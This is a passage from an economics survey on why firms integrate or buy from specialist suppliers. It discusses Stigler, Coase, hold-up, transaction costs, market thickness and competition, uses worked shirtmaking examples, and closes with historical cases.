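De Fontenay and Hogendorn reply that Stigler was trying to solve a problem that does not exist, because he confused economies of scale with economies of specialisation. A firm has economies of scale when its average cost falls as it produces more. A group of producers has economies of specialisation when it gets more out of the same labour by dividing the work more finely. De Fontenay and Hogendorn write economies of specialisation as *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*) > *f*(*x*, *y*). If *x* is yarn, *y* is buttons and *z* is specially made needles, the same total labour makes more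 shirts when some of it goes into making the needles.

A small shirt industry might have five workshops of ten people, each doing its own spinning and sewing and making its own needles. Together they make 500 shirts a day, or ten a person. A larger industry has fifty workshops, also of ten people, of which one makes only needles, nine only spin and forty only sew. They make 7,500 shirts a day, or fifteen a person. Labour per shirt falls as the industry's output grows, although no workshop has become any bigger. Someone who plotted only labour per shirt against the industry's output might mistakenly conclude that a single firm of 500 people would have the lowest costs. De Fontenay and Hogendorn think Stigler made this mistake when he posed his monopoly dilemma. Young had made a similar point in a letter to Frank Knight, quoted by Perälä, that a larger output means more plants, but "more highly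 specialized establishments" rather than similar ones.

Stigler's dilemma arises if the savings come from scale. If they come from specialisation, an industry whose costs are falling can have many small firms, and merging the forty sewing shops would gain nothing.

Stigler could answer by pointing to the needle workshop, which serves all forty sewing shops. Whether needle makers can compete depends on why one workshop can supply them all. If the needle makers are just well practised, ten of them working separately would do as well as ten under one roof, and they could compete. If they use a costly machine, the firm with the most customers has the lowest costs, and monopoly is again a danger, this time in the needle trade. Young attributed most of the savings to machines and other roundabout methods, so his theory is closer to the second case, the one that worried Stigler. He avoided the difficulty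 by assuming that most industries have "effective, though elastic, limits" to the economical size of a firm, but Stigler was trying to explain where such limits come from.

De Fontenay and Hogendorn rule out a monopoly in the final product in their own model by assuming that putting the inputs together gets harder as a firm grows. They acknowledge that this is very similar to Stigler's answer.

Stigler also shared more of Young's wider view than the criticism suggests. His theory lets suppliers hand work on to further specialists, and he warned that he treated causation as one-way only for the sake of simplicity, since the forces were "highly interdependent". He expected American methods to disappoint small economies that copied them, because those economies would lack the network of auxiliary industries that the methods rely on, including the specialists who improve materials and products.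 Yang and Ng's *Specialization and Division of Labor* places him and Young in the same classical tradition, distinct from the economics that Marshall built. The charge of confusion therefore holds against the way Stigler set up his dilemma, but much less against his theory of stages.

Neither kind of saving determines who should own the workshops. De Fontenay and Hogendorn stress that both concern the best way to allocate labour and other resources, and that vertical integration is a separate decision. The needle makers, spinners and sewers could be fifty independent firms or fifty departments of one company, with the same people doing the same work. Young did not address this distinction when he moved from specialised work to specialised firms. Which arrangement is cheaper depends on whether dealing with another firm costs more than running another department.

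## The cost of buying from other firms

Fourteen years before Stigler's article, the British economist Coase (1937) asked in *The Nature of the Firm* what determines whether work is divided among separate firms or among departments of one company. Economists of the time held that prices coordinate production, so that workers leave one trade for another when the other pays more. But within a company, a workman usually changes departments because a manager tells him to. Coase wanted to know why companies exist if prices can coordinate production.

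Coase concluded that using the price system has a cost. A buyer has to find out what sellers charge, then negotiate and sign a separate contract for each purchase. One long contract would save some of this work, but the longer it runs, the harder it is for the buyer to say in advance exactly what it will need. Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for goods. A shirtmaker can order yarn for next March, but it cannot list today every task a seamstress will have to do then. So it hires her, and she agrees to follow its instructions, within limits, for a wage.

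Managing people also has costs, or one giant firm could produce everything. Coase expected these costs to rise as a firm takes on more activities, especially if those activities are dissimilar or far apart, because the person in charge makes more mistakes and uses people and machines less well. A firm therefore grows until doing one more thing itself costs as much as buying it. An invention such as the telephone can make firms larger or smaller, depending on whether it cuts the cost of managing more than the cost of buying.

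A firm that takes over a single stage of production may not deal much less with other firms. A shirtmaker that starts weaving to avoid buying cloth has to buy yarn instead.

Some of Coase's contemporaries thought that firms exist because of the division of labour, since someone has to coordinate the specialists' work. Coase replied that prices already coordinate it, so specialisation cannot explain why managers do so in some cases and prices in others.

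### Hold-up

From the 1970s, the American economist Oliver Williamson and others tried to explain which purchases from other firms are costly. They put most weight on asset specificity, their term for the way some equipment and skills lose much of their value outside one business relationship.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shirtmaker wants an unusual yarn that no other firm uses. To make it, a spinner would have to buy a special frame for £6,000, which this one order will wear out, and spend £4,000 on cotton and labour. The yarn is worth £14,000 to the shirtmaker, and the two firms agree on a price of £11,000. The spinner expects to gain £1,000 and the shirtmaker £3,000.

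The spinner then buys the frame, which it could resell for only £1,000. The shirtmaker finds fault with the samples and offers £7,000. The spinner would lose £3,000 by accepting and £5,000 by refusing and selling the frame, so it accepts. It would accept any price above £5,000. Economists call this a hold-up. The spinner can also hold up the shirtmaker, because a shirtmaker that has promised shirts to shops and cannot get the yarn elsewhere in time may have to pay nearly £14,000.

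A spinner that expects this will not buy the frame, and the two firms miss a gain of £4,000. If the shirtmaker buys the frame itself, it has nobody to bargain with. Even if it spins less efficiently and spends £11,500 in all, it gains £2,500.

A perfect contract would prevent the hold-up, but no contract covers every dispute about whether a sample is good enough. Inside one company, a senior manager can settle such a dispute without a negotiation or a lawsuit. Williamson thought the drawbacks of this arrangement were weaker incentives, internal politics and information that fails to reach senior managers. He therefore expected firms to buy simple things and to make the things that would expose them to a hold-up if they bought them.

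Ownership is only one possible remedy. Bresnahan and Levin (2012), in *Vertical Integration and Market Structure*, give the example of power stations that stand next to a coal mine and can burn only certain kinds of coal. Some of their owners also own the mine and others sign long contracts with it, and there is little evidence that owning the mine works better. They also describe the best-known case in this literature, General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body. In 1919 Fisher, which made metal car bodies, agreed to supply only General Motors for ten years at cost plus a margin, and in 1926 General Motors bought the rest of the company. Some economists think Fisher had exploited the contract by using costly methods. Coase and others think the firms were already on close terms and disagreed about where to build a plant. Bresnahan and Levin note that both accounts fit the theory, so the theory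 is useful for describing cases but hard to disprove.

The danger of a hold-up also depends on the size of the market. Suppose that twenty shirtmakers come to use the unusual yarn, and that one of the others would pay £10,800 for the order. The spinner can now refuse any lower offer, so it loses at most £200 if its original customer breaks a promise. Bresnahan and Levin point out that a small market may have room for only one supplier and one buyer, who then depend on each other, while a larger one can support several of each. Growth therefore favours buying by reducing the danger of a hold-up as well as by allowing fixed costs to be shared. This works only if the new buyers want the same yarn, because every spinner still depends on one customer if each buyer wants a different kind.

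### The cost of coordinating specialists

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, first published in 1992, Becker and Murphy (1994) challenge Smith's claim itself. They agree that people who concentrate on fewer tasks usually produce more. But they think specialisation is more often limited by the cost of coordinating specialists whose tasks depend on one another, and by how much people know, than by the size of the market.

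Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dividing shirtmaking among *n* workers lets each produce 10√*n* shirts a day, but that each worker loses one shirt a day for every colleague whose work has to fit with theirs.

| Workers in the team | Shirts per worker before coordination | Shirts lost to coordination | Shirts per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| 16 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
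| 25 | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| 36 | 60 | 35 | 25 |

The best team has 25 workers and makes 650 shirts a day. If buyers take only 400, the market limits the team to 16. If they take 6,500, ten teams of 25 will supply them, and nobody specialises any further. Better knowledge can make the best team larger. If each worker could produce 12√*n* shirts, the best team would have 36 people, however large the market was.

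Large towns offer some support for this view. A town with fifty tailors has enough work for some of them only to cut and others only to sew. If they all do both, something other than the number of customers must be stopping them from specializing. But the Highland nailer clearly lacked customers. Which limit applies more often is an empirical question that cannot be settled with a model.

In Stigler's theory, firms specialise more because managing many stages is difficult, whereas in Becker and Murphy's account, specialisation itself is hard to coordinate, so people divide their work less than they otherwise would. Becker and Murphy's argument is mainly about how finely people divide work and leaves open whether the specialists should belong to the same firm.

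### Does scale require a separate owner?

Buying pays when *F*/*q* − *F*/*Q* > *t*. Stigler concentrated on the left side, the saving from sharing a fixed cost, and Coase on *t*, the cost of dealing with a supplier. Stigler made fun of those who believe that "transactions between firms are expensive and those within firms are free", and recommended that they study the Birmingham gun trade of about 1860. A master gun-maker there seldom had a factory. He bought barrels, locks and triggers from independent makers and passed them along a chain of craftsmen who each did one operation.

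The joke is unfair to Coase, who never thought that dealings within firms were free and used their rising cost to explain why firms stop growing. The gun trade is also weaker evidence than it looks. Parts moved constantly from one workshop to another, so most of the workers were packed into a small district, and dealing was cheap partly because they were so close together. Stigler himself suggested in a footnote that this way of organising the trade was poor at technical experiment, since American methods later transformed gunmaking.

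Coase's followers, along with de Fontenay and Hogendorn, raise the more serious objection that production costs do not determine who should own a stage. Langlois's *Economic Change and the Boundaries of the Firm* (1988) directs this objection at Stigler. If one stage of a factory has spare capacity, its owner can expand the other stages until they use it up, or can sell the surplus. Large-scale production does not even require a single owner. The fourteenth-century Arsenal of Venice had an enormous workforce on one site, but according to Leijonhufvud's *Capitalism and the Factory System* (1986), it consisted of many craftsmen who owned their tools and traded with one another.

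In the first yarn example, each of the fifty shirtmakers needs 1,000 kilos of yarn a year and spins it for £2 a kilo. If one of them instead spins 50,000 kilos, keeps 1,000 and sells the rest to its rivals, its yarn costs £1.02 a kilo, the same as a specialist's. The objection is therefore correct that scale does not require a separate spinning firm.

But forty-nine of the fifty shirtmakers still stop spinning and buy their yarn, as Stigler predicted. The exception is the fiftieth, which keeps spinning. One firm could do all the spinning for its own use only if the fifty merged, and the merged firm would then face rising costs in sewing and selling.

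The fiftieth shirtmaker may not keep its mill for long either. A firm that supplies its competitors can deliver late in the busy season to sell more of its own shirts, and it can see from their orders how much they plan to make. Bresnahan and Levin describe such arrangements as a source of complex strategic problems. Suppose the other shirtmakers would pay 10 pence a kilo more to a spinner that makes no shirts. The mill would then earn £4,900 a year more as an independent company. Keeping it saves its owner only £300, the cost of dealing with a supplier for 1,000 kilos at 30 pence a kilo, so the owner does better to sell it.

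So Stigler's outcome still holds despite the objection, but part of his explanation does not. Scale explains why most shirtmakers buy their yarn. They buy it from an independent spinner because dealing with a rival costs more, which is a transaction cost of the kind Coase had in mind. Firms and markets can also grow together here, since the spinning firm gets bigger as the others buy more. *Toward a Unified Transaction Cost Theory of Economic Organization* (Davis, 2003) has a formal model in which firms are likewise larger where they trade more with one another.

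### Owners who do not use their own inputs

American data suggest that it is common for a firm to own a supplier but sell nearly all of the supplier's output to other firms, as a shirtmaker might do with yarn from its own mill. In *Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?*, Atalay, Hortacsu and Syverson (2012) used surveys from 1993 and 1997 that recorded where American plants sent their goods. They looked at plants whose owners also had plants in an industry that uses the product, and counted a shipment as internal if it went to a postal area where the firm had a plant in that industry. Their sample contained about 67,500 yearly plant records and 6.3 million shipments.

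Almost half of these plants shipped nothing to users of the product within their own firm, and the median plant sent 0.4 per cent of its shipments to such users. Only 1.2 per cent of the plants supplied their own firm exclusively. Those plants were large, so internal shipments made up 16 per cent of the total by value.

A plant might still meet all its owner's needs with a small part of its output, as the mill in the example does. Where they had the data, Atalay and colleagues checked this by comparing a firm's internal shipments with the amount its other plants used. When they matched goods by type, 60 to 65 per cent of the firms that both made and used a good sent none of their output to the plants that used it.

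They suggest that firms own successive stages of production mainly to share knowledge, such as management and marketing knowledge. Their evidence is that, after a takeover, a plant tends to start selling in places where its new owner already sold and making products its new owner already made. On this view, buying a supplier is much like buying a firm in a neighbouring line of business.

The surveys behind their data covered only goods that leave a plant, so a steelworks that rolls its own hot ingots on the spot would show no shipment between the two stages. Stages that save the most by being together are likely to be in one plant, where these figures do not cover them. For separate plants, however, the finding undermines the assumption, shared by Stigler and Coase, that a firm that owns two successive stages uses the output of one in the other. Counting the companies that own successive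 plants, as Stigler did for 1919 and 1937, therefore does not show how many of them make their own inputs.

### When the technology is new

Both sides have so far treated the cost of dealing with suppliers as fixed. Langlois thinks it changes as an industry ages, and that Stigler's conclusion, if taken narrowly, is "probably exactly backwards". Stigler's argument is about the size of a market, but "growing" and "declining" describe its rate of change. Rapid growth usually comes with innovations that require several stages of production to change at once, and Langlois expects firms to integrate when that happens.

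One of his examples is container shipping, which he takes from the economist David Teece. It needed special ships and special port equipment, and neither was much use without the other. Lorry owners, though, could easily adapt their existing trailers. An innovator in this position has to persuade shipowners and ports to invest in something that nobody has seen work. They may ask a high price for the risk or not understand the idea, so it can be cheaper for the innovator to hire people and tell them what to do.

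Once the new method has succeeded, firms no longer need to persuade suppliers and can buy what they used to make. Integrated firms also learn, since their managers get better at running several stages, but Langlois expects learning to favour buying on the whole. The sequence is the same as in Stigler's theory, but the cause is the spread of knowledge. To separate the two explanations, Langlois sorted industries by market size and speed of change.

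| | Small market | Large market |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change | Little division of labour, firms do most stages themselves (the Scottish Highlands in 1776) | Fine division of labour among independent firms (nineteenth-century gunmaking) |
| Rapid change | Little division of labour, firms do most stages themselves (Apple in its early years) | Fine division of labour inside integrated firms (the large American corporations of the late nineteenth century) |

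The explanations disagree about large markets whose technology is changing fast. If only size mattered, such a market would have independent specialists. Langlois also thinks that an industry that grew in sudden bursts may remain more integrated than one that reached the same size slowly, in which case size alone would not predict how either is organised.

Langlois later looked more closely at everyday transaction costs such as fees, inspection and handling. Williamson had called asset specificity the most critical feature of a transaction, but Langlois (2005), in *The Secret Life of Mundane Transaction Costs*, thinks these everyday costs probably explain much more. His main example is American wheat. Before the railways, merchants shipped wheat in sacks that buyers could trace to a particular farmer, so they could judge its quality by his reputation. The sacks cost two to four cents each,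 and men had to carry them on and off every boat. After the railways came, grain elevators could handle wheat in bulk, but this mixed the crops of many farmers. Chicago's grain exchange therefore set standard grades and appointed inspectors, so that buyers could trust wheat from farmers they had never heard of.

Grades had to be agreed on only once, and they replaced costs that merchants had paid on every sack. If, for example, the new system costs $50,000 a year and saves five cents a bushel, it covers its cost once the market handles a million bushels a year. The transaction cost *t* is therefore lower in a larger market, which strengthens Stigler's prediction. The saving depends on the volume of the whole trade, so small merchants get it as well as large ones.

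### Firms that are good at different things

Jacobides and Winter (2003), in *Capabilities, Transaction Costs, and Evolution*, try to explain why anyone works to lower transaction costs. Like Stigler, they start with an industry in which every firm performs all the stages of production, though they expect such an industry only where the input is as new as the product.

They then add that firms differ in what they do well. Suppose one shirtmaker spends 60 pence a shirt on yarn and £4.40 on sewing, while another spends 90 pence and £4.10, so a shirt costs each of them £5. If the first spun for both and the second sewed for both, a shirt would cost £4.70, so trade pays as long as dealing with each other costs less than 30 pence a shirt. This doesn't require increasing returns at either stage. The two firms now have a reason to agree on standard yarn and simple contracts, which other firms can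 copy at little cost. But if one firm were better at both stages, it would gain nothing from buying and would probably grow at the other's expense.

An industry can also improve faster when separate firms handle each stage. In Jacobides and Winter's model, firms reinvest their profits, so those with low costs grow and the industry's average cost falls. An integrated firm that spins well but sews badly has to spend part of its profits expanding its sewing too. If skill in one stage is unrelated to skill in the other, and costs vary equally in both, average cost at first falls twice as fast when the stages are separate. If the firms that spin well also sew well, separating the stages makes no difference.

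Their main case is American mortgage lending. After the Second World War, local savings institutions found borrowers, made the loans, kept them and collected the payments. In 1981 many of these institutions ran out of money to lend and laid off their loan officers, but told some of them to bring in borrowers on their own and share the fee. Independent mortgage brokers grew out of such arrangements, and lenders set up departments to buy loans from them. Larger mortgage banks had already separated finding borrowers from managing loans internally, which made it easier to see how different firms could divide the work.

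Brokered loans defaulted more often than loans that lenders made themselves, so dealing with outsiders still had a cost. Lenders accepted it because selling loans to local families and managing financial risk require different people, pay and knowledge. Stigler expected firms to take work back when business shrinks, but the split began when lenders were short of money and cutting staff. One industry is not enough to settle the question, especially one that Jacobides and Winter chose to illustrate their own theory.

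## Entry, market power and the supplier who never appears

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that a supplier exists and charges little more than its costs. Stigler expected this to happen by itself, with one spinner opening once the shirtmakers together used enough yarn to keep it busy, and others following until yarn was cheap. But an industry can use plenty of yarn and still have only two spinners, if licensing rules or a shortage of skilled people keep others out. It can even have none, if nobody will build a mill before the shirtmakers promise to buy and no shirtmaker will close its own spinning room before there is a mill.

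### When new suppliers cannot enter

If only a few firms sell yarn, each can charge well above its cost. The shirtmaker adds its own mark-up to that price, so people who buy shirts pay two mark-ups. Economists call this double marginalisation. A shirtmaker that spins its own yarn avoids the spinner's mark-up but has to pay for a spinning frame. The frame costs the same however much yarn the shirtmaker uses, so buying one is more likely to save money for a shirtmaker that uses a lot of yarn.

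Suppose again that a frame costs £1,000 a year and that cotton and labour cost £1 a kilo, and ignore the cost of dealing with a supplier. Let the spinners' mark-up be £1.80 a kilo divided by one more than the number of spinners, so two spinners charge 60 pence above cost and five charge 30. *Equilibrium structures in vertical oligopoly* (Abiru, Nahata and colleagues, 1998) derives a mark-up of this form for suppliers that compete by choosing how much to produce. Buying yarn is cheaper than spinning it when a shirtmaker would pay less than £1,000 a year in mark-ups.

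| Market | Shirtmakers | Spinners | Kilos per shirtmaker | Mark-up per kilo | Mark-ups paid per shirtmaker | Cheaper to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 2 | 1,000 | 60p | £600 | buy |
| Four times larger, nobody enters | 5 | 2 | 4,000 | 60p | £2,400 | make |
| Four times larger, spinners enter | 5 | 5 | 4,000 | 30p | £1,200 | make |
| Four times larger, spinners and shirtmakers enter | 10 | 5 | 2,000 | 30p | £600 | buy |

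In the small market each spinner earns £1,500 above the cost of cotton and labour, which covers the cost of its frame. A third spinner would push the mark-up down to 45 pence and earn only £750, so it stays out. The larger market has room for five spinners, but if nobody new can enter, the original two keep charging a mark-up of 60 pence on four times as much yarn. The shirtmakers then do better to spin their own. Even if new spinners enter, buying is better only when new shirtmakers enter too and keep each firm's needs modest.

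In Elberfeld's model, integration falls as the market grows if firms enter freely and compete, as Stigler predicted. If entry into the supplying industry is restricted or suppliers collude, integration rises with the size of the market instead. Suppose the spinners form a cartel that charges a mark-up of 90 pence a kilo, and any new spinners join it. A shirtmaker that needs 1,000 kilos of yarn pays £900 in mark-ups and keeps buying, but one that needs 2,000 would pay £1,800, so it buys a frame and spins its own.

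Two spinners about to lose all five shirtmakers would have reason to cut their price. At a mark-up of 24 pence, a shirtmaker that needs 4,000 kilos would pay £960 and stay, and each spinner would still earn £2,400 on 10,000 kilos. Stigler's ceiling on the first specialist's price rests on this threat of losing customers. In the model of Abiru and colleagues, however, firms decide whether to integrate before suppliers set their prices. A spinner cannot win a customer back by promising a lower price, because it would charge 60 pence again once the shirtmakers had sold their frames. Which assumption is better depends on whether the firms can sign a long contract that fixes the price, and Coase's reasons for thinking such contracts difficult apply here too.

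### Why identical firms may choose differently

In *Asymmetric Vertical Integration*, Buehler and Schmutzler (2004) analyse a market with a fixed number of firms. Two equally efficient shirtmakers can each buy one of two spinners. If one does, it gets yarn at cost, while its rival has to buy from the only spinner left. The gain from integrating grows with the square of the market's size, measured by the number of shirts people would buy if the price covered only the cost of sewing.

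Suppose that there are two shirtmakers, that owning a spinner costs £40,000 a year, and that the price of a shirt has to fall by £1 to sell another thousand. In a market of 10,000 shirts, the first shirtmaker to integrate would gain £12,400 a year before paying for the spinner, so neither integrates. At 20,000 shirts the first would gain £49,700 but the second only £33,300, so one integrates and the other goes on buying yarn, although they started out identical. At 30,000 shirts the gains are £111,800 and £75,000, and both integrate.

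The second firm gains less from integrating because its integrated rival has already taken some of its sales, so it saves the mark-up on fewer shirts. For the same reason, Buehler and Schmutzler expect the more efficient and therefore larger firm to be the one that integrates. They mention oil refining in the United States, where many large refiners also extract crude oil or sell petrol and those that do neither tend to be smaller. The British package holiday industry in the 1990s had likewise split into large integrated companies and small separate ones.

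Firms can also choose to integrate and end up worse off. Abiru and colleagues model two spinners and two shirtmakers, with no fixed cost for a spinning room. A spinner and a shirtmaker gain by merging whatever the other pair does. But when both pairs merge, they earn a tenth less than they did as four separate firms, because they compete harder. Customers benefit, since the merged firms sell more shirts at a lower price.

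The arrival of specialised suppliers does not always help customers either. Elberfeld (2003), in *The Emergence of Intermediate Markets and Social Welfare*, found that consumers gain nothing while some firms still make the input and others buy it. For example, if some shirtmakers spin their own yarn and others buy it, the price of a shirt still has to cover the costs of those that spin, so it does not fall. If anyone can start making shirts, the shirtmakers that buy yarn cannot keep the saving, and the specialised spinners get all of it. Letting more spinners in does not necessarily help, because they can enter until their profits vanish, leaving each with too little work to keep the savings from size.

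### Waiting for one another

In de Fontenay and Hogendorn's model, any firm could become a supplier, so scarce suppliers are not the difficulty. Every firm has the same fixed stock of critical resources, such as specialised workers or machines, and divides it between two inputs that both get cheaper to make in quantity. Firms can also trade inputs, but part of each purchase is lost on the way. The share that survives is *k*, so if a firm buys ten units and only nine contribute to its output, *k* is 0.9. A low *k* stands for a high transaction cost.

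Suppose each firm has ten workers, a shirt needs one unit of yarn and one set of buttons, and *n* workers on either input make *n*² units. A firm that does everything puts five workers on each input and makes 25 shirts. If one firm makes only yarn and another makes only buttons, each makes 100 units. If 90% of what they send each other survives (*k* = 0.9), each keeps about 47 units, sends 53 and receives 47, so each makes 47 shirts instead of 25. In this example, trade raises output as long as more than a third of what they send survives. In the model, assembling the inputs also gets harder as a firm makes more, which would shrink the gain here but not change the threshold.

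Suppose that one firm specialises in yarn while the others go on doing everything. It has 100 units of yarn, no buttons and nobody to trade with, so it makes no shirts. Whatever the value of *k*, no firm gains by specialising alone, so the industry can stay integrated long after splitting up would have made every firm more productive. A fall in transaction costs does not change this, since the lone specialist still has no partner.

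Two firms that agreed to specialise together could escape in this example, so something else must prevent the agreement. De Fontenay and Hogendorn describe an industry that could support either four integrated firms or five specialists, three in one input and two in the other. The five would produce more at lower cost. But the two making the scarcer input would earn more than the other three, so each of the original four wants to be one of the two. Some would also have to shut down working equipment and rely on a rival for what they used to make. If they refuse, the industry stays integrated. Refusing may even be in their interest, because when demand is inelastic, a larger output brings in less money.

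All the specialists in this model still make the final good, but Stigler's spinner is an outsider, and an outsider can break the deadlock by bearing the early losses. Suppose shirtmakers each spin 1,000 kilos of yarn at £2 a kilo, and buying it instead adds a dealing cost of 30 pence a kilo. A new spinner that offers yarn at £1.50 saves its first customer 20 pence a kilo, whether or not anyone else buys. The spinner earns 50 pence a kilo towards its £1,000 frame, so it loses £500 a year with one customer and breaks even with two. Anyone who can afford that £500 loss can start the market. The obstacle becomes serious when a supplier needs forty customers to break even, or when its equipment is useless if the others do not come.

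### Thick and thin markets

Even after a market for an input exists, each firm that leaves it makes it worse for the rest. McLaren's (2000) *"Globalization" and Vertical Structure* starts from the danger of hold-up, which is smaller when the supplier can sell to other buyers. A firm that makes its own input is no longer one of those buyers, so the market becomes thinner.

The unusual yarn in the earlier example costs the spinner £10,000 to make, and its customer then offers only £7,000. The spinner can refuse if another shirtmaker needs the yarn that season and would pay £10,800. If twenty other shirtmakers buy yarn, and each has a one in ten chance of needing this one, the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent, and the spinner expects to receive about £10,340, so it makes the yarn.

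Then six shirtmakers install their own frames. Each remaining shirtmaker now has only fourteen others beside it, the chance falls to 77 per cent, and the spinner expects about £9,930. It therefore stops making the yarn, and the fifteen shirtmakers that would have gone on buying it have to spin too. The six had no reason to consider this cost to the others. In an earlier version of the paper, *'Globalization' and Vertical Structure* (1996), McLaren concluded that, for this reason, there tends to be too much integration.

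Two countries with the same technology and the same number of firms can therefore settle into different arrangements, with most firms in one country buying their inputs because most others do, and most firms in the other making their own. Neither size nor cost explains the difference, so the explanation must lie in the history of the two industries.

Trade between countries can move an industry from making to buying. If two countries have ten shirtmakers each, a spinner in either of them has nine other possible buyers and expects about £9,330, so nobody makes the yarn. If the borders open, the spinner has nineteen other possible buyers and expects about £10,290, so the yarn gets made. McLaren therefore expects open economies to have leaner, less integrated firms, and counts this as a gain from trade separate from the usual ones. No factory has to grow for this to happen, so this is another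 case in which the number of buyers has the effect that Stigler attributed to the size of the market.

*Contract Incompleteness, Globalization and Vertical Structure* provides some evidence for the prediction, using data on more than 14,000 firms in 45 developing countries. A producer's technology intensity raised its likelihood of integrating by less in more open countries and in countries with better institutions for enforcing contracts. This fits the idea that outside buyers and good courts both protect suppliers, but the paper compares firms with different technology and doesn't directly test whether markets get thicker. McLaren himself cautioned in *Trade and Market Thickness* (2003) that a thicker market can weaken long-run relationships, since a shirtmaker that can easily replace its spinner has less reason to treat it well.

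In McLaren's model firms copy one another, so the firms in an industry should switch from one arrangement to the other more or less together. In Buehler and Schmutzler's model firms tend to do the opposite of their rivals, because one shirtmaker's integration makes the other's less profitable, so an industry should contain a mixture of integrated and unintegrated firms. Buehler and Schmutzler allow that their result can reverse when a rival's integration raises the price of the input steeply, because the remaining firm then has a strong reason to integrate too.

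### Can there be too much competition?

All this suggests that more competition leads to more buying, but Aghion, Griffith and Howitt (2006), in *U-shaped relationship between vertical integration and competition*, argue that beyond some point it may lead to less. They build on the property rights theory of the firm, in which ownership matters because it changes each side's bargaining power when they divide the profit, and therefore how hard each side works beforehand.

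In one model, a producer tries to develop a new product, and a supplier then tries to develop a component for it. If the producer owns the supplier, they split the profit equally. If the supplier is independent, rival producers may offer to buy its component. The closer the rivals' costs are to the producer's, the more the rivals can offer, and the larger the share of the profit the producer has to give the supplier. A larger share makes the supplier try harder, which also helps the producer, up to a point.

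The table is based on an assumed profit of £100,000 and a supplier whose chance of success is the square of its share of that profit, so a supplier that gets half succeeds a quarter of the time.

| | Supplier's share | Supplier's chance of success | Producer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer owns the supplier | 50% | 25% | £12,500 |
| Independent, moderate competition | 60% | 36% | £14,400 |
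| Independent, strong competition | 80% | 64% | £12,800 |
| Independent, very strong competition | 90% | 81% | £8,100 |

With moderate competition, the producer does better to leave the supplier independent. With very strong competition, the supplier takes nearly everything, so the producer has little reason to develop new products and prefers to own the supplier. As competition increases, integration therefore becomes less attractive at first and then more attractive, which gives the U. With other assumptions about how strongly the supplier responds to its share, integration may instead only fall or only rise.

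Aghion and colleagues used data on plants from 1980 to 1992 to see which pattern British manufacturing followed. They paired each industry with each industry that supplied at least one per cent of its costs, and counted a firm as integrated if it owned a plant in each. On average, just under 15 per cent of the firms in a pair were integrated. They measured competition by the entry rate, the number of new firms as a share of all firms.

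Aghion and colleagues found that integration did fall and then rise with entry into the producing industry, but not by much. In the estimates that also allow for entry among suppliers and for the firms' age, size and foreign ownership, integration is lowest when about 21 per cent of firms are new, at 1.6 percentage points below its level with no entry. When they counted only foreign entrants, which tend to be larger, integration began to rise at an entry rate below three per cent, so it rose over most of the range. They stress that these are correlations.

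In their figures for the supplying industry, more entry, starting from low levels, went together with more integration. Stigler's argument, and Elberfeld's with free entry, would lead one to expect the opposite. The entry rate may be a poor measure of how easy entry is, since an industry can have many new firms because many old ones have just failed. And as Atalay and colleagues found in America, a firm that owns a plant in the supplying industry does not necessarily use its output. Still, the result does not support the idea that firms hand work over as soon as suppliers appear.

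### Price controls, cartels and Alcoa

Stigler knew that firms might integrate even when suppliers were plentiful. He thought the most important reason, apart from the size of the market, was that governments or monopolies kept the price from settling between what an extra unit costs to make and what it is worth to the buyer.

Stigler's most striking example was the wave of mergers in the United States during and just after the Second World War, when the government controlled prices and rationed materials. Suppose the legal price of a radio cabinet was $10 and cabinet makers produced 1,000 a month, because an extra one would have cost more than $10 to make. Radio makers would have paid up to $16 for it, but the law forbade them. A radio maker that bought the cabinet factory no longer had to buy cabinets at the legal price, so it could make more until an extra one cost as much as it was worth.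 If that happened at $13 and 1,300 cabinets, the merger created a gain of $900 a month, which is half of the $6 gap times the 300 extra cabinets. Stigler explained in this way why radio manufacturers moved into cabinets and steel firms into fabricated products. These firms integrated when buyers wanted more than they could get, although his main theory would predict that firms buy more from others at such times.

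A cartel has a similar effect. The Rhenish-Westphalian coal syndicate, which German mine owners formed in 1893, raised prices and sold on rigid terms. Most of the steel industry had bought its fuel until then, but steel companies now began to acquire mines. So did the engineering firm Krupp, the chemical company Badische Anilin- und Sodafabrik, the shipping line Norddeutscher Lloyd and even the cities of Cologne and Frankfurt.

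Stigler explained why steelworks could afford the mines despite the high price of coal. Each member of a cartel may sell only its quota. A mine that could produce 100,000 tons but may sell only 60,000, at three marks a ton above cost, earns 180,000 marks a year. A steelworks that uses 100,000 tons a year would save 300,000 marks by owning the mine, provided that coal for its own furnaces does not count against the quota. The mine is worth more to the steelworks than to its current owner, so they can agree on a price. This is Elberfeld's case of suppliers that collude, and it shows why a large buyer is the most likely to stop buying from a cartel.

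In Stigler's other example the monopolist itself moved into its customers' business. Alcoa sold aluminium ingots to manufacturers. Aluminium cable had to compete with copper, while some other aluminium products had no close rival. Suppose Alcoa charged 20 cents a pound for ingots and cable would sell only at 18. If Alcoa sold ingots to cable makers for less, they could resell them to makers of the other products. By making the cable itself, Alcoa could sell it at 18 cents and keep the ingot price at 20 for everyone else.

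An independent cable maker that paid 20 cents for its metal would have lost at least two cents on every pound, however much cable people bought. A large market for a stage of production does not attract specialists if the only seller of their material also competes with them. Stigler thought that integration might make entry harder in general, since a newcomer that does not want to depend on its rivals for supplies or customers needs the capital and knowledge to run several stages.

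## Industries that split up and industries that combined

In Stigler's life cycle, firms give up stages of production as their industry grows and take them back as it declines. The most direct way to check this is to follow industries over time and see which stages firms gave up or took on, when, and why. Some histories fit well, but in others firms took on more stages while their market was growing fast.

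### Textile machinery

Marx remarked that spinning machines existed before anyone made a living by building them, "just as men wore clothes before there were such people as tailors". Rosenberg (1963) quotes the remark in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, and it is almost literally true of the American machine building he describes.

The first successful American cotton mill opened in Rhode Island in 1790. Britain banned the export of plans and models of its spinning machines, so the owners hired Samuel Slater, a young Englishman who had worked in a cotton mill. Copeland's *The Cotton Manufacturing Industry of the United States* describes how he rebuilt the machines from memory. Benjamin Franklin had thought it nearly hopeless to move a large manufacturing operation to another country in this way, because each worker knows only his own part and "is lost without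 his fellows". Slater's success suggests that in 1790 one person could still know enough about the machinery to rebuild it.

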